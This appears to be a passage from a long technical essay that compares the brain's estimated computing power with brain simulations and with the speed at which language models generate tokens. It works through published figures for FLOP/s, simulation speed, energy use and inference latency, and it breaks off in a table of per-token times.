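An estimate has to allow for computation in a neuron's branches, but an example from Carlsmith shows that the allowance can be small. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOPs and turning the sum into an output takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch adds up 100 of them and computes its own output, and the cell body then combines the ten results and computes a final one. The total is 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs, or 11 per cent more. A branching tree can't have more points that compute an output than it has inputs,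 so the total could rise at most about elevenfold.

This argument works only if the synapses and the branches are updated equally often. If the program updates synapses once per spike but has to check every branch each millisecond, then 100 or 1,000 branches could multiply the total by 100 or 1,000. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty in estimating how much computation it takes to determine whether a neuron fires.

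### Why slow chemistry may add little

Spikes are only part of the brain's activity. Synapses grow stronger and weaker, cells make new proteins, and hormones and other chemicals change how whole regions behave. Carlsmith argues that most of this would add little to the FLOP/s estimate because it happens so rarely.

The growth of new synapses is a clear example. One study that Carlsmith cites found that adult mice lose and replace 3 to 5 per cent of their dendritic spines (the small bumps on dendrites where most excitatory synapses form) in two weeks. If a human brain replaced 5 per cent of 10¹⁵ synapses in that time, it would replace about 40 million a second. Even at a million FLOPs per replacement, this would require only 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, near the bottom of his range.

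Changes in the strength of existing synapses are more frequent, so Carlsmith looked at how much computation known learning rules need. The simplest rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two cells it connects, and need perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, calculates how each connection contributed to an error. Each step takes about as much computation as running the network once, so it roughly doubles the total. A more elaborate model gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which keeps new memories from overwriting old ones. Carlsmith estimated, with great uncertainty, that this model would multiply the computation by 2 to 30. He concluded that 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event would cover learning too.

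The brain's energy use is loosely consistent with this conclusion. Lennie estimated that ordinary electrical signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. If learning required a thousand times as much computing as signalling, it would have to do that computing with less energy.

Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to the brain's other signals. Neuropeptides, signalling molecules that include oxytocin, spread through the fluid between cells and usually reach whole groups of neurons. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptides, and cells that make oxytocin release about one packet every few seconds. If every neuron released one packet every three seconds, there would be about 3 × 10¹⁰ releases a second, at least 300 times fewer than the lowest estimate of synaptic events.

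Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, can also respond to signals and influence neurons. Older sources give a ratio of 10 to 50 glia per neuron, but more recent counts put it at about one to one. An average glial cell uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith reckons that even if each glial cell needed as many FLOP/s as a neuron, including glia would increase the total by less than a factor of two.

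Carlsmith's argument is weaker for electrical synapses, where current flows directly from one cell into the next. They are fast and pass signals continuously instead of waiting for a spike. If a model had to update them every millisecond, one electrical synapse would need as much computation as 1,000 chemical synapses that each receive one spike a second. Electrical synapses would then have to be less than a thousandth as common as chemical ones to be negligible. Carlsmith expects them to add little, mainly because neuroscientists tend to treat them as minor.

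More generally, a slow process can require frequent computation, as Carlsmith acknowledges. A synapse might change its strength only once an hour, yet need to monitor its calcium level every millisecond to determine when to change. Some learning rules depend on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes, although a program can often calculate those differences when a spike arrives.

### A billion proteins in every cell

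Slow events can still add up if enough of them happen at once. A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules. If every one of them in every neuron worked at the pace of the median enzyme, the brain's total would be

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁹ proteins × 10 reactions a second = 10²¹ events a second

That is 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range and about a million times the peak throughput of an H100. It is an overestimate, because many proteins are structural and don't catalyse anything, and because enzymes work at full speed only when they have plenty of raw material. But even if only one protein in a hundred were active, there would be 10¹⁹ events a second. If each event contributed separately to the brain's thinking, the slowness of chemistry would be no reason to leave it out of the estimate.

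In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (2002) made a similar argument against Kurzweil, who expected computers to match the brain's processing speed by about 2020. Thagard proposed counting proteins as well as neurons as processors. He gave the number of processors as "a billion times 100 billion, or 10¹⁷", but the product is 10²⁰. He then supposed that a hormone-releasing neuron might influence a million others, and multiplied by a million to reach 10²³ calculations a second. The corrected product would give 10²⁶.

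Correcting the arithmetic doesn't make the estimate sound, because Thagard multiplied a number of proteins by a number of connections without saying how often anything happens, so the result isn't a rate. The factor of a million is also hard to defend, because a hormone that reaches a million neurons carries the same message to all of them. A computer could work out the message once and then apply it to each neuron, and the work of applying it would depend on the number of neurons, not the number of proteins.

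Thagard's other arguments are better. Proteins inside a cell can act as switches, and mathematicians have proved that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any calculation that a computer can. Hormones and other signals that don't pass through synapses also affect whether a neuron fires, so a model that includes only synaptic inputs will sometimes predict firing incorrectly. Thagard concedes that little direct evidence links high-level problem solving to particular neurotransmitters or hormones. He argues instead that chemistry affects mood, and mood affects memory, judgment and creativity. This is good evidence that chemistry influences thought, but much weaker evidence that each of 10²⁰ proteins contributes separately, since a change in the overall level of one chemical could have the same effects.

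### Do the molecules do cognitive work?

A count of proteins can't by itself distinguish a brain from other organs. Thagard's figure of a billion proteins applies to a typical cell of any kind, and a human liver has at least as many cells as a brain has neurons. By this count, a liver would have roughly as much computing power as a brain. Most of the proteins in a neuron presumably do what they do in a liver cell, such as releasing energy from food, repairing damage and replacing worn-out parts.

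Energy also limits how many of the 10²¹ events could be switches. Switching a protein by phosphorylation uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, which supplies about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. At 10²¹ a second, these reactions would need 80 watts, four times the brain's whole supply. The brain spends much of its 20 watts on pumping ions, so it can't be switching proteins this way at anything like that rate. Some useful events, such as glutamate binding to a receptor, need no fuel of their own.

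Carlsmith gives a cautionary example from computer hardware. The V100 GPU has about 20 billion transistors and a clock rate of about 1 GHz. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per clock cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The chip's actual capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Every transistor is necessary to the computation, but it takes a great many of them to produce one useful result. The same is probably true of proteins, though not necessarily in a similar ratio.

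Identical molecules also do not need to be followed separately. A cell's billion proteins come in about 10,000 kinds, with an average of 100,000 copies of each. If the copies are well mixed, only the number of active ones matters to the rest of the cell. Updating 10,000 totals ten times a second in each of 10¹¹ neurons would take 10¹⁶ updates a second, 100,000 times fewer than 10²¹. This probably simplifies too much, because the proteins at one synapse can be in a different state from those at the next. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses needed its own totals for 1,000 kinds of protein, the number would rise to 10¹⁸. Each update could also take several FLOPs. The neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla, whom Carlsmith cites, suggested a rate between these two, about 10¹⁷ chemical "computations per second" for the brain, or a million in each neuron.

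*A Neuroscience Levels of Explanation Approach to the Mind and the Brain* (Rolls, 2021) proposes that events inside neurons, in whole neurons and in networks take place together to perform a single computation. On that view, adding the molecular events to the spikes would count the same work twice. Millions of molecules may take part when calcium enters a nerve ending and neurotransmitter opens channels on the other side of the synapse, but the result is one synaptic event, for which Carlsmith has already allowed up to 100 FLOPs.

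Each neuron could still contain a large hidden computation. A neuron affects other cells only through the signals it sends, and it sends fairly few. That is some evidence against a large computation, but not proof, because a short answer can take a lot of work. Factoring one number of about 800 bits took the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core, although the number and its factors would fit in a few lines of text. But we lack evidence that neurons solve problems of this sort. The digit-recognition test that Beniaguev and colleagues proposed would be one way to look for it. Until a test like that succeeds, 10²¹ is better read as a count of the brain's chemical activity than as an estimate of its computing power.

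The deep-network model, Dettmers's sum and the protein count all give estimates near 10²¹, but they don't corroborate one another. The first measures the computation needed to predict a model cell, the second multiplies synapses by branches, and the third counts reactions. Dettmers explicitly excluded the proteins on which the third estimate is entirely based.

### One brain and one accelerator

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and sees a less than 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ equals roughly 0.01 to 100 H100s.

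Such a result can look strange beside a clock that ticks ten million times as fast as a neuron's peak firing rate. The explanation is in how many operations happen at once:

H100: 1.83 billion cycles a second × 541,000 operations per cycle = 9.9 × 10¹⁴ a second

Brain: 1 spike a second × 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 FLOP per spike = 10¹⁵ a second

The chip's clock ticks 1.83 billion times for every spike that reaches an average synapse. But the brain has about 1.85 billion times as many synapses as the chip has operations in a cycle, so the two advantages almost cancel. The close match is partly luck, because the brain's figure could easily be 100 times higher or lower. Even so, one brain and one accelerator can have roughly the same throughput when their rates differ by a factor of ten million or a billion.

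An H100 would need more than the brain's arithmetic throughput to match what the brain does. Carlsmith's estimates assume that the computer also has the right software, enough memory, and connections fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. If the software has to represent every synapse, an H100 has far too little memory. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Storing the synapses would take 1,250 to 12,500 H100s, even if one could do all the arithmetic.

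## How fast computers simulate brains

Brain simulations are the most direct test of what happens when electronic parts do the work of neurons. Their speeds range from 10,000 times faster than real time, for a small network on special analog hardware, to about 30,000 times slower, for the detailed Blue Brain model that Stiefel and Coggan used. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) name memory and the links between chips, not processing power, as the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain.

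### One step of a simulation

Most simulators move the whole network forward by one short time step, then repeat. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides each cycle into four phases. In the *update* phase, each processor core calculates the new voltages of its neurons and notes which ones have fired. In the *collocate* phase, the cores pack the identities of the fired neurons into short lists. In the *communicate* phase, they send the lists to the cores that store the synapses. In the *deliver* phase, those cores look up all the synapses of the listed neurons and add each one's strength to a queue for the receiving neuron. The queue has a slot for each future step, so a signal that takes 1.5 milliseconds to travel along an axon waits for 15 steps of 0.1 milliseconds before it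 takes effect.

A standard test network gives an idea of how much work this is. In the early 2010s Potjans and Diesmann built a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface, which neuroscientists call the cortical microcircuit. It has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, or 3,880 per neuron. The neurons are very simple. Inputs push a neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires when it crosses a threshold. On average each one fires 3.2 times a second, so in a step of 0.1 milliseconds

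77,169 neurons × 3.2 spikes a second × 0.0001 seconds ≈ 25 spikes

Those 25 spikes cross about 96,000 synapses, and each crossing needs one addition. Even if updating a neuron takes another 10 operations, the whole step needs fewer than a million operations. An H100 at its peak rate could do that in about a nanosecond, but the fastest simulation of this network takes 4,400 nanoseconds per step.

Most of the difference comes from finding and moving data. The 96,000 active synapses are an unpredictable selection from 300 million, and the neurons they lead to are scattered through memory. On an H100, a read from off-chip memory takes about 160 times as long as a multiply-add, so a core can spend far longer fetching a synapse than using it. Arithmetic units that handle many numbers at once help little, because every addition goes to a different address. In the simulation by Schöfmann and colleagues,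 delivery is the slowest of the four phases and updating the neurons is the fastest.

The steps also have to happen in order, because a neuron's next voltage depends on the spikes that have just reached it. Extra chips therefore can't start on a step before the previous one has finished. In the microcircuit, some signals arrive after only 0.1 milliseconds, so the cores have to exchange spikes at every step, 10,000 times for each second of brain activity.

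### The race to simulate one square millimetre

When the microcircuit model was new, simulating one second of its activity took a computer several minutes. It has since become the usual benchmark for brain simulators. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of attempts to run it faster. The table gives the fastest result for each kind of hardware. A real-time factor below 1 means the simulation ran faster than real time.

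| Year | Simulator | Hardware | Real-time factor | Time per 0.1 ms step | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 12 boards of low-power cores | 1.00 | 100 µs | 601 nJ |
| 2022 | NEST | 2 servers, 256 cores | 0.53 | 53 µs | 480 nJ |
| 2023 | GeNN | 1 RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 | 27 µs | 74 nJ |
| 2023 | neuroAIx | 35 reconfigurable chips | 0.05 | 5 µs | 48 nJ |
| 2026 | Schöfmann and colleagues | 4 Graphcore IPUs | 0.044 | 4.4 µs | 13 nJ |

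Clock rate explains very little of the difference in simulation speed. SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine (one whose design borrows from the nervous system), has cores that run at only 200 MHz. In 2018 it took 20 seconds to simulate each second of activity, because its designers had planned for steps of 1 millisecond and the microcircuit needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds. A year later it ran in real time on the same kind of chip, after its programmers changed how they divided the work among the cores and removed a burst of spikes at the start of the run. NEST, a program for ordinary computers, took 2.5 seconds per simulated second on 12 servers in 2018, although server processors run at gigahertz rates.

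At the top of the table, too, the RTX 4090's rated clock is 36 per cent faster than the IPU's, but its simulation is six times slower. This is partly because the IPU simulation uses four chips and the RTX 4090 is only one. Much of the remaining gap is probably the time needed to start programs on a GPU. GeNN has to start four for every step, and Senk and colleagues estimate that each start takes at least about 2.5 microseconds. The resulting 10 microseconds per step would alone limit GeNN to about ten times life speed.

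### Where 8,000 clock cycles go

The record in October 2026 is 22.7 times life speed. Graphcore designed its IPU (intelligence processing unit) for machine learning, and the chip has an unusual layout, with 1,472 cores that each have 624 kilobytes of memory right beside them. A core can read any part of its own memory in 6 clock cycles, and the microcircuit just fits on four IPUs, so the simulation needs no off-chip memory at all. Even so, a step takes thousands of cycles:

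0.1 milliseconds ÷ 22.7 = 4.4 microseconds

4.4 microseconds × 1.85 GHz ≈ 8,100 cycles

The IPU's clock rate is about nine million times the firing rate Bostrom gives for neurons. But simulating one second of neural activity takes 10,000 steps of 8,100 clock cycles each, so the simulation runs 22.7 times as fast as real time.

The four chips run 35,328 threads (separate streams of instructions), and each thread processes an average of only 2.7 synapses per step. But the spikes aren't evenly distributed, and after each operation every core has to wait for the slowest one. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the busiest thread typically has about 18 active synapses, nearly seven times the average.

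Their main innovation is how they assign synapses to cores. They divide the sending neurons into 16 groups and the receiving neurons into 368, and give each of the 5,888 cores the synapses that run from one sending group to one receiving group. Each core then has to check spikes from only one sending group. With more sending groups, each thread would have fewer spikes to check, but the active synapses would be concentrated on fewer threads, with about 38 on the busiest thread if there were 92 groups. With 4 groups, the load would be more even, but every thread would have to check about four times as many spikes, and the look-up tables would no longer fit in the cores' memory.

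Adding chips may speed up a simulation only a little, or even slow it down. When Schöfmann and colleagues spread the microcircuit over eight IPUs, each core had half as much to do, but a step took 6.4 microseconds instead of 4.4 because the spikes had farther to travel. The speed-up fell from 22.7 to 15.6. A second server made NEST 26 per cent faster, cutting its real-time factor from 0.67 to 0.53. Amdahl's law leaves out the time spent passing messages, so it doesn't predict that extra processors can slow a program down.

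Researchers would like to reach 100 times life speed. At that speed a step would last one microsecond, and sending one message between two servers takes about half a microsecond on a modern network and 5 microseconds on an older one. Senk and colleagues expected even ten times life speed to be hard to reach on ordinary processors and GPUs without much better algorithms, but thought 100 times was plausible for purpose-built designs. The IPU result complicates this forecast, because a commercial chip with a new algorithm passed ten times life speed by a wide margin. But it is only slightly faster than the 2023 record, which suggests that the easy gains have already been made.

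Researchers want faster simulations mainly to study learning, which takes a brain hours or days. At 22.7 times biological speed, simulating a day of activity in the microcircuit takes about an hour. Running many simulations in parallel is not always a substitute for speed, because researchers often need one result before deciding what to try next.

### Larger models run slower

The microcircuit contains less than a millionth of the brain's neurons, and no simulation of anything close to a whole human brain has a published speed faster than real time. The table lists some of the larger models, with the microcircuit for comparison.

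| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Detail | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical microcircuit | 77,000 | 300 million | 4 IPUs | point neurons | 0.044 |
| Macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | point neurons | about 15 |
| Human hemisphere | millions | billions | 768 cores | columns of spiking neurons | about 94 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | biophysical neurons | no figure here |
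| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | no record of individual synapses | no figure here |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | point neurons, fixed synapses | cannot be stated |

The macaque model is the easiest to compare with the microcircuit, because it consists of 32 similar patches of cortex, one for each area of the monkey's visual system. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) gave each patch its own V100 GPU and needed about 15 seconds of computing for each second of activity. In 2018, a single V100 needed 1.84 seconds for each second of the microcircuit's activity. The macaque simulation was therefore about eight times slower, although each GPU held only about 2.5 times as many synapses as the microcircuit. The software and the amount of firing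 also differed, but messages between GPUs probably caused much of the remaining gap. Golosio and colleagues identify the exchange of spikes between machines as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons.

*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues, 2024) describes the human-hemisphere model, which joins layered columns of cortex with long-range connections traced by brain imaging. The model has millions of neurons, so it is only a sample of a hemisphere, whose cortex has about 8 billion. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026), simulating 10 seconds takes around 200 core-hours on a machine with 768 cores. If all the cores were busy throughout, the simulation would take about 16 minutes, or 94 times as long as the activity it simulates.

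Detail slows simulations even more than size does. Bossard and colleagues also describe a biophysically detailed model of the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. Simulating ten minutes of its activity took about six days on clusters of 120 processors, roughly 860 times slower than real time. Detailed neurons need far more arithmetic, so arithmetic takes a much larger share of the running time than in the microcircuit.

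The mouse-cortex model by Kuriyama and colleagues (2025) is the largest of the detailed models here. It simulated 9 million neurons on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, each roughly one computer. That is about 62 neurons per node, while CerebroSim put 4.7 million on each node of LineShine, a newer Chinese supercomputer. LineShine's nodes are more powerful, but most of the 75,000-fold difference comes from how much biological detail each model leaves out.

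Human-scale models have far fewer synapses per neuron than the microcircuit, which has 3,880. The Digital Brain, which Lu and colleagues published in 2024, averages about 560, and CerebroSim has about 1,160. Golosio and colleagues point out that the Digital Brain also doesn't store information about individual synapses. Their own largest run did, for 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. They calculate that a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses would fit on JUPITER, a European supercomputer. This projection is based on how much memory smaller runs used and doesn't cover how fast such a network would run.

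Zanichelli and colleagues give only one speed for a human-scale simulation, that of the cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement and contains most of the brain's neurons. The simulation ran on Japan's K computer, 578 times slower than real time.

### CerebroSim

The biggest simulation to date, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), ran on 11.2 million cores. Its 100 trillion synapses match the low end of Carlsmith's range for the human brain. The machine sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, or 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the computation took about 2,900 seconds.

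The paper doesn't give the amount of biological time the run covered, so we can't tell how fast it was compared with a brain. To run in real time, the simulation would have had to cover 48 minutes of brain activity. If it covered one second, it ran 2,900 times slower than real time. The rate of 24.44 petaFLOP/s doesn't settle this, because a computer can do any number of operations a second and still take a long time to simulate each second of biology. That rate also can't be compared with Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a brain, which is for a computer that keeps pace with a brain.

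Each LineShine node has a peak of 120.6 trillion operations a second, so 18,432 of them could in theory do 2.2 × 10¹⁸. CerebroSim used about 1.1 per cent of that, so most of the machine's arithmetic capacity was idle, as with the microcircuit.

Messages are again much of the problem. On average, a process (one of 16 on each node) sends only 357 bytes at a time, while the network needs messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed. Those 357 bytes may have to reach many thousands of other processes. CerebroSim therefore passes spikes along in stages, like a postal system with sorting offices, and bundles those going the same way.

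The program also takes advantage of axons being slow. A signal that needs many time steps to travel along a simulated axon doesn't have to reach the other node until it is due, and the average delay in CerebroSim is 76 steps. The program sends urgent spikes first, then uses spare time to send later ones early while the cores keep computing. Compared with the standard method, in which every process receives every spike and discards those it doesn't need, this improved the whole program's performance by 59 to 262 per cent.

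With so much work on each node, adding nodes speeds up the simulation. Going from 4,608 to 18,432 nodes made the whole-brain simulation about 3.8 times as fast, close to the ideal of 4. A model of half a brain also sped up almost in proportion up to 9,216 nodes, but doubling that number made it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the nodes no longer had enough computing to do while they waited for messages. The microcircuit on eight IPUs is well past that point. A large brain model can therefore use a huge number of chips efficiently, but only until each chip's share of the work becomes small, so adding chips can't shorten the steps indefinitely.

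CerebroSim saves memory by regenerating its synapses instead of storing them. Whenever a neuron fires, the program feeds the neuron's identity and a few other numbers into a random-number generator, which produces the same list of target neurons, connection strengths and delays each time. In a test on less than 1 per cent of the brain, this technique and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 22 per cent of what a conventional method needed. The technique works only if the synapses never change, because synapses altered by learning would each need a stored record, which would raise memory use again.

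### Power for a human-scale simulation

A hypothetical computer that spent one picojoule on each synaptic event could run a brain's worth of them on 100 watts. Real simulators need thousands of times as much. The four IPUs used 11,362 joules to simulate 15 minutes of the microcircuit, or about 13 nanojoules per synaptic event. For a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses that each receive one spike a second, that comes to

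10¹⁴ events a second × 13 × 10⁻⁹ joules = 1.3 megawatts

A living brain uses 20 watts. With Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events a second, the simulation would need between 130 kilowatts and 13 megawatts. At the middle figure of 10¹⁴, it would need about 30 megawatts to run 22.7 times as fast as a living brain, and 1.3 million megawatts to run a million times as fast, which is slightly more than the generating capacity of the United States.

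The true figures would probably be higher. The 13 nanojoules cover only the IPUs, without the host computer or cooling, whereas neuroAIx's 48 nanojoules include circuit boards and external memory. The calculation also assumes that neurons fire a third as often as they do in the microcircuit. Much of the chips' power use would stay the same at that lower rate, so each event would use more energy. Messages would also have farther to travel. If each synapse took 7 bytes, as it does on the IPU, 10¹⁴ synapses would fill about 780,000 IPUs.

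Still, 1.3 megawatts is about 60 million times less than the roughly 80 trillion watts that Blue Brain's results imply for simulating a human brain in real time. Better hardware accounts for some of the difference, but most of it surely comes from simulating far simpler neurons.

Energy per synaptic event fell from 9,940 nanojoules for NEST on 12 servers in 2018 to 13 for the IPUs in 2026. Speed and efficiency improved together because a machine that draws the same power and finishes in half the time uses half the energy. An efficient machine can still be slow, though. One reconfigurable chip uses an estimated 9 nanojoules per event, less than the IPUs, but runs the microcircuit only slightly faster than real time. Senk and colleagues estimate that a synaptic event in the brain uses 19 to 760 femtojoules, 17,000 to 690,000 times less than the IPUs use.

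### Analog chips that run 10,000 times faster

BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, uses small analog circuits that behave like neurons, whereas the machines above calculate what a neuron would do. The voltage in each circuit rises, leaks away and triggers a pulse according to much the same equations as the voltage across a cell membrane, but 10,000 times faster. The circuits all run at once, without time steps and without fetching each neuron's voltage from memory. One second of activity takes a tenth of a millisecond, for a real-time factor of 0.0001.

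This is by far the highest speed-up on record, but the researchers ran a reduced version of the microcircuit model and changed its synapses to suit the hardware. BrainScaleS-1 fills an entire silicon wafer with 196,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses, a seventh of the synapses the microcircuit needs. Each circuit accepts only a limited number of inputs, so researchers have to join several circuits to give one neuron a realistic number, which leaves fewer neurons.

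The newer BrainScaleS-2 has 256 synapses per neuron circuit and 131,072 per chip. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the microcircuit would need more than 2,000 of these chips. With the same number of synapses per chip, a human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would need more than 700 million chips.

If many such chips were joined together, the messages between them would have to speed up too. At 10,000 times life speed, a synaptic delay of 0.1 milliseconds shrinks to 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels 3 metres. A message between two neighbouring GB200 chips takes 0.79 microseconds, which would correspond to 7.9 milliseconds of brain time. That delay would be acceptable for some long, slow axons but far too long for a signal to a nearby cell. Analog hardware has therefore shown that electronic neurons can be extremely fast when they have few connections and sit close together, but not yet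 that a brain-sized network could be that fast.

Senk and colleagues give an upper limit of 12 nanojoules per synaptic event for BrainScaleS-1, about the same as for the IPUs, although BrainScaleS-1 runs 440 times as fast. It uses an old manufacturing process, with features of 180 nanometres, so a modern version could be considerably more efficient.

### A fast simulation need not think

A simulator passes the microcircuit benchmark if its neurons fire at the right rates, with the right regularity, and with the right correlations between pairs. This is a sensible test of whether a program simulates the model correctly, but a very weak one of whether the model does what cortex does, because the network has never learned anything and its connections are random apart from rules about how many run between each type of cell.

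Senk and colleagues report that the benchmark's correlation measures stay the same if every synapse of a given type has the average strength for that type. A simulated network can therefore match these measures without the differences between individual synapses that are thought to hold much of what an animal has learned. A mathematical theory that treats each population of neurons as a whole can also reproduce the average firing rates and correlations without simulating any spikes.

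CerebroSim has a similar limitation at a much larger scale. Brain scans determine how strongly its regions connect, but its individual synapses are random. Feng and colleagues show that a sample of 5,638 neurons fires steadily under normal settings and more erratically under settings that imitate epilepsy. This may be useful for medicine, but it isn't evidence that the model can recognise a face or add two numbers, and they don't claim that it can.

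Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, and an emulation, which reproduces them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on a person's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

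The data for such an emulation don't exist for any mammal. No one has recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers have mapped all the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, and a model with roughly 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses reproduces some of the known behaviour of its circuits. A single GPU can simulate a nervous system of that size, so in this case at least, missing knowledge is a bigger obstacle than computer speed.

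How much detail an emulation would need is also unknown. Bossard and colleagues argue that the right amount depends on the question, and that for many questions a few variables for each population of neurons are better than millions of spikes. A simulated brain could run far faster than the figures above suggest if it could still think when simplified that much, but it would run far slower if thinking depends on the chemistry inside each synapse.

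A simulated brain might also have to learn from years of experience. Simulating twenty years would take about 10 months at the microcircuit's record speed and nearly 1,900 years at the speed of the human-hemisphere model. Neither model changes its synapses in these runs, and adding learning would make both slower. Starting from a scan of an adult brain, including its memories, would avoid the wait, but nobody can make such a scan.

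These speeds apply only to machines that imitate neurons. An AI system doesn't have to exchange spikes 10,000 times for every second of thought. Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, which suits a GPU much better than performing 96,000 additions at scattered addresses.

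## How fast deployed AI systems think

A language model's arithmetic suits a GPU, but the model has to do much of it in order. It writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three quarters of an English word. To choose each token, the model passes the text so far, including the token it has just produced, through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of a few matrix multiplications, which combine large blocks of numbers. Because each layer works on the output of the one before, the model has to run them one after another, and it has to finish them all before it can start the next token.

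A model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer performs 200 multiplications in sequence for each token, and 100,000 for an answer of 500 tokens. A model's serial speed is the number of tokens it produces per second in one stream, regardless of how many streams a data centre runs at once.

Models read much faster than they write because all the tokens of a user's text are available from the start, so the chips can process them together. Eight H100s at half their peak rate could put 10,000 tokens through a model with 70 billion parameters (stored connection strengths) in about 0.4 seconds. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour, about 5,000 times as long. Very long texts reduce this advantage for some models. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* reports that the wait for the first output token grew almost in proportion to the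 text's length for two Claude models, and faster than that for two versions of GPT-5.6.

### Fifty tokens a second

In January 2024 Ege Erdil used this chain of steps to argue against comparing clock rates with firing rates. His post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, takes the A100 GPU as its example. Any matrix multiplication took that chip at least 4.5 microseconds, because of delays in memory and in starting programs. A multiplication large enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy took about 100 microseconds. For 200 in sequence:

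200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second

The A100's clock ticks 28 million times in those 20 milliseconds, which is about seven million times as fast as Bostrom's neuron. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* describes the resulting 50 tokens a second as not far from human reading speed. This understates the model's speed a little, since 50 tokens is about 37 words and people read about four words a second. But the model is still only about nine times as fast as a human reader, a far smaller gap than the one between the clock and the neuron.

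The 100 microseconds reflects what was economical in 2024, but faster multiplications are physically possible. A provider can speed up each multiplication by splitting it among many chips, though this uses each chip less efficiently. If each of the 200 multiplications took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the model would write about 1,100 tokens a second, not counting the time for messages between the chips.

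Erdil also claimed that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people. He reasoned that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that a token takes 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations, so a brain has enough computing power to produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, though no person can write that fast. One commenter objected that a chip's FLOP/s counts results that can be taken out of it, while a brain's FLOP/s is an estimate of what goes on inside. I think the objection is right. Erdil's calculation compares throughput fairly, but it doesn't show how long either system takes to finish anything.

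### What dedicated hardware would cost

In the main reply to the post, an engineer who works on AI chips argued that the 20 milliseconds was a limit of general-purpose hardware. He proposed, as discussed above, giving every connection in a network its own arithmetic unit. A network the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion connections, would need about 310,000 times as many units as an H100 has.

He allowed ten clock cycles for each step through the network. At the H100's speed, 200 such steps would take 1.1 microseconds, and the model would generate nearly 900,000 tokens a second. If each of 100 layers also had to send its results to another chip, at the 0.79 microseconds per message that Shen and colleagues measured between neighbouring GPUs, the messages would add 79 microseconds. The speed would fall to about 12,500 tokens a second, still 250 times Erdil's figure.

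Renting 310,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $620,000 an hour. With a single stream, each layer would sit idle about 99 per cent of the time while the token passed through the others. The engineer conceded that slower, shared hardware earns much more money from the same silicon. He also saw no value in such speed at the time, because a model left to run would go badly wrong within minutes.

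### Why more chips eventually slow a model down

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, replaced the rough calculation with a model of how providers split a network among GPUs. In its simplest form:

time per token = L × 4 × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + M / (N × B)

The first part is the time the chips spend exchanging results. L is the number of layers, N is the number of chips, and 4 is the number of multiplications per layer that require an exchange. The second part is the time the chips spend reading the model's parameters from memory, where M is the size of the parameters and B is the memory bandwidth of one chip. Each chip has to read its share of the parameters again for every token.

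Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of parameters, and an H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes a second. The formula then gives these times:

| H100s | Reading memory | Exchanging results | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 | 42.4 ms | 24 |
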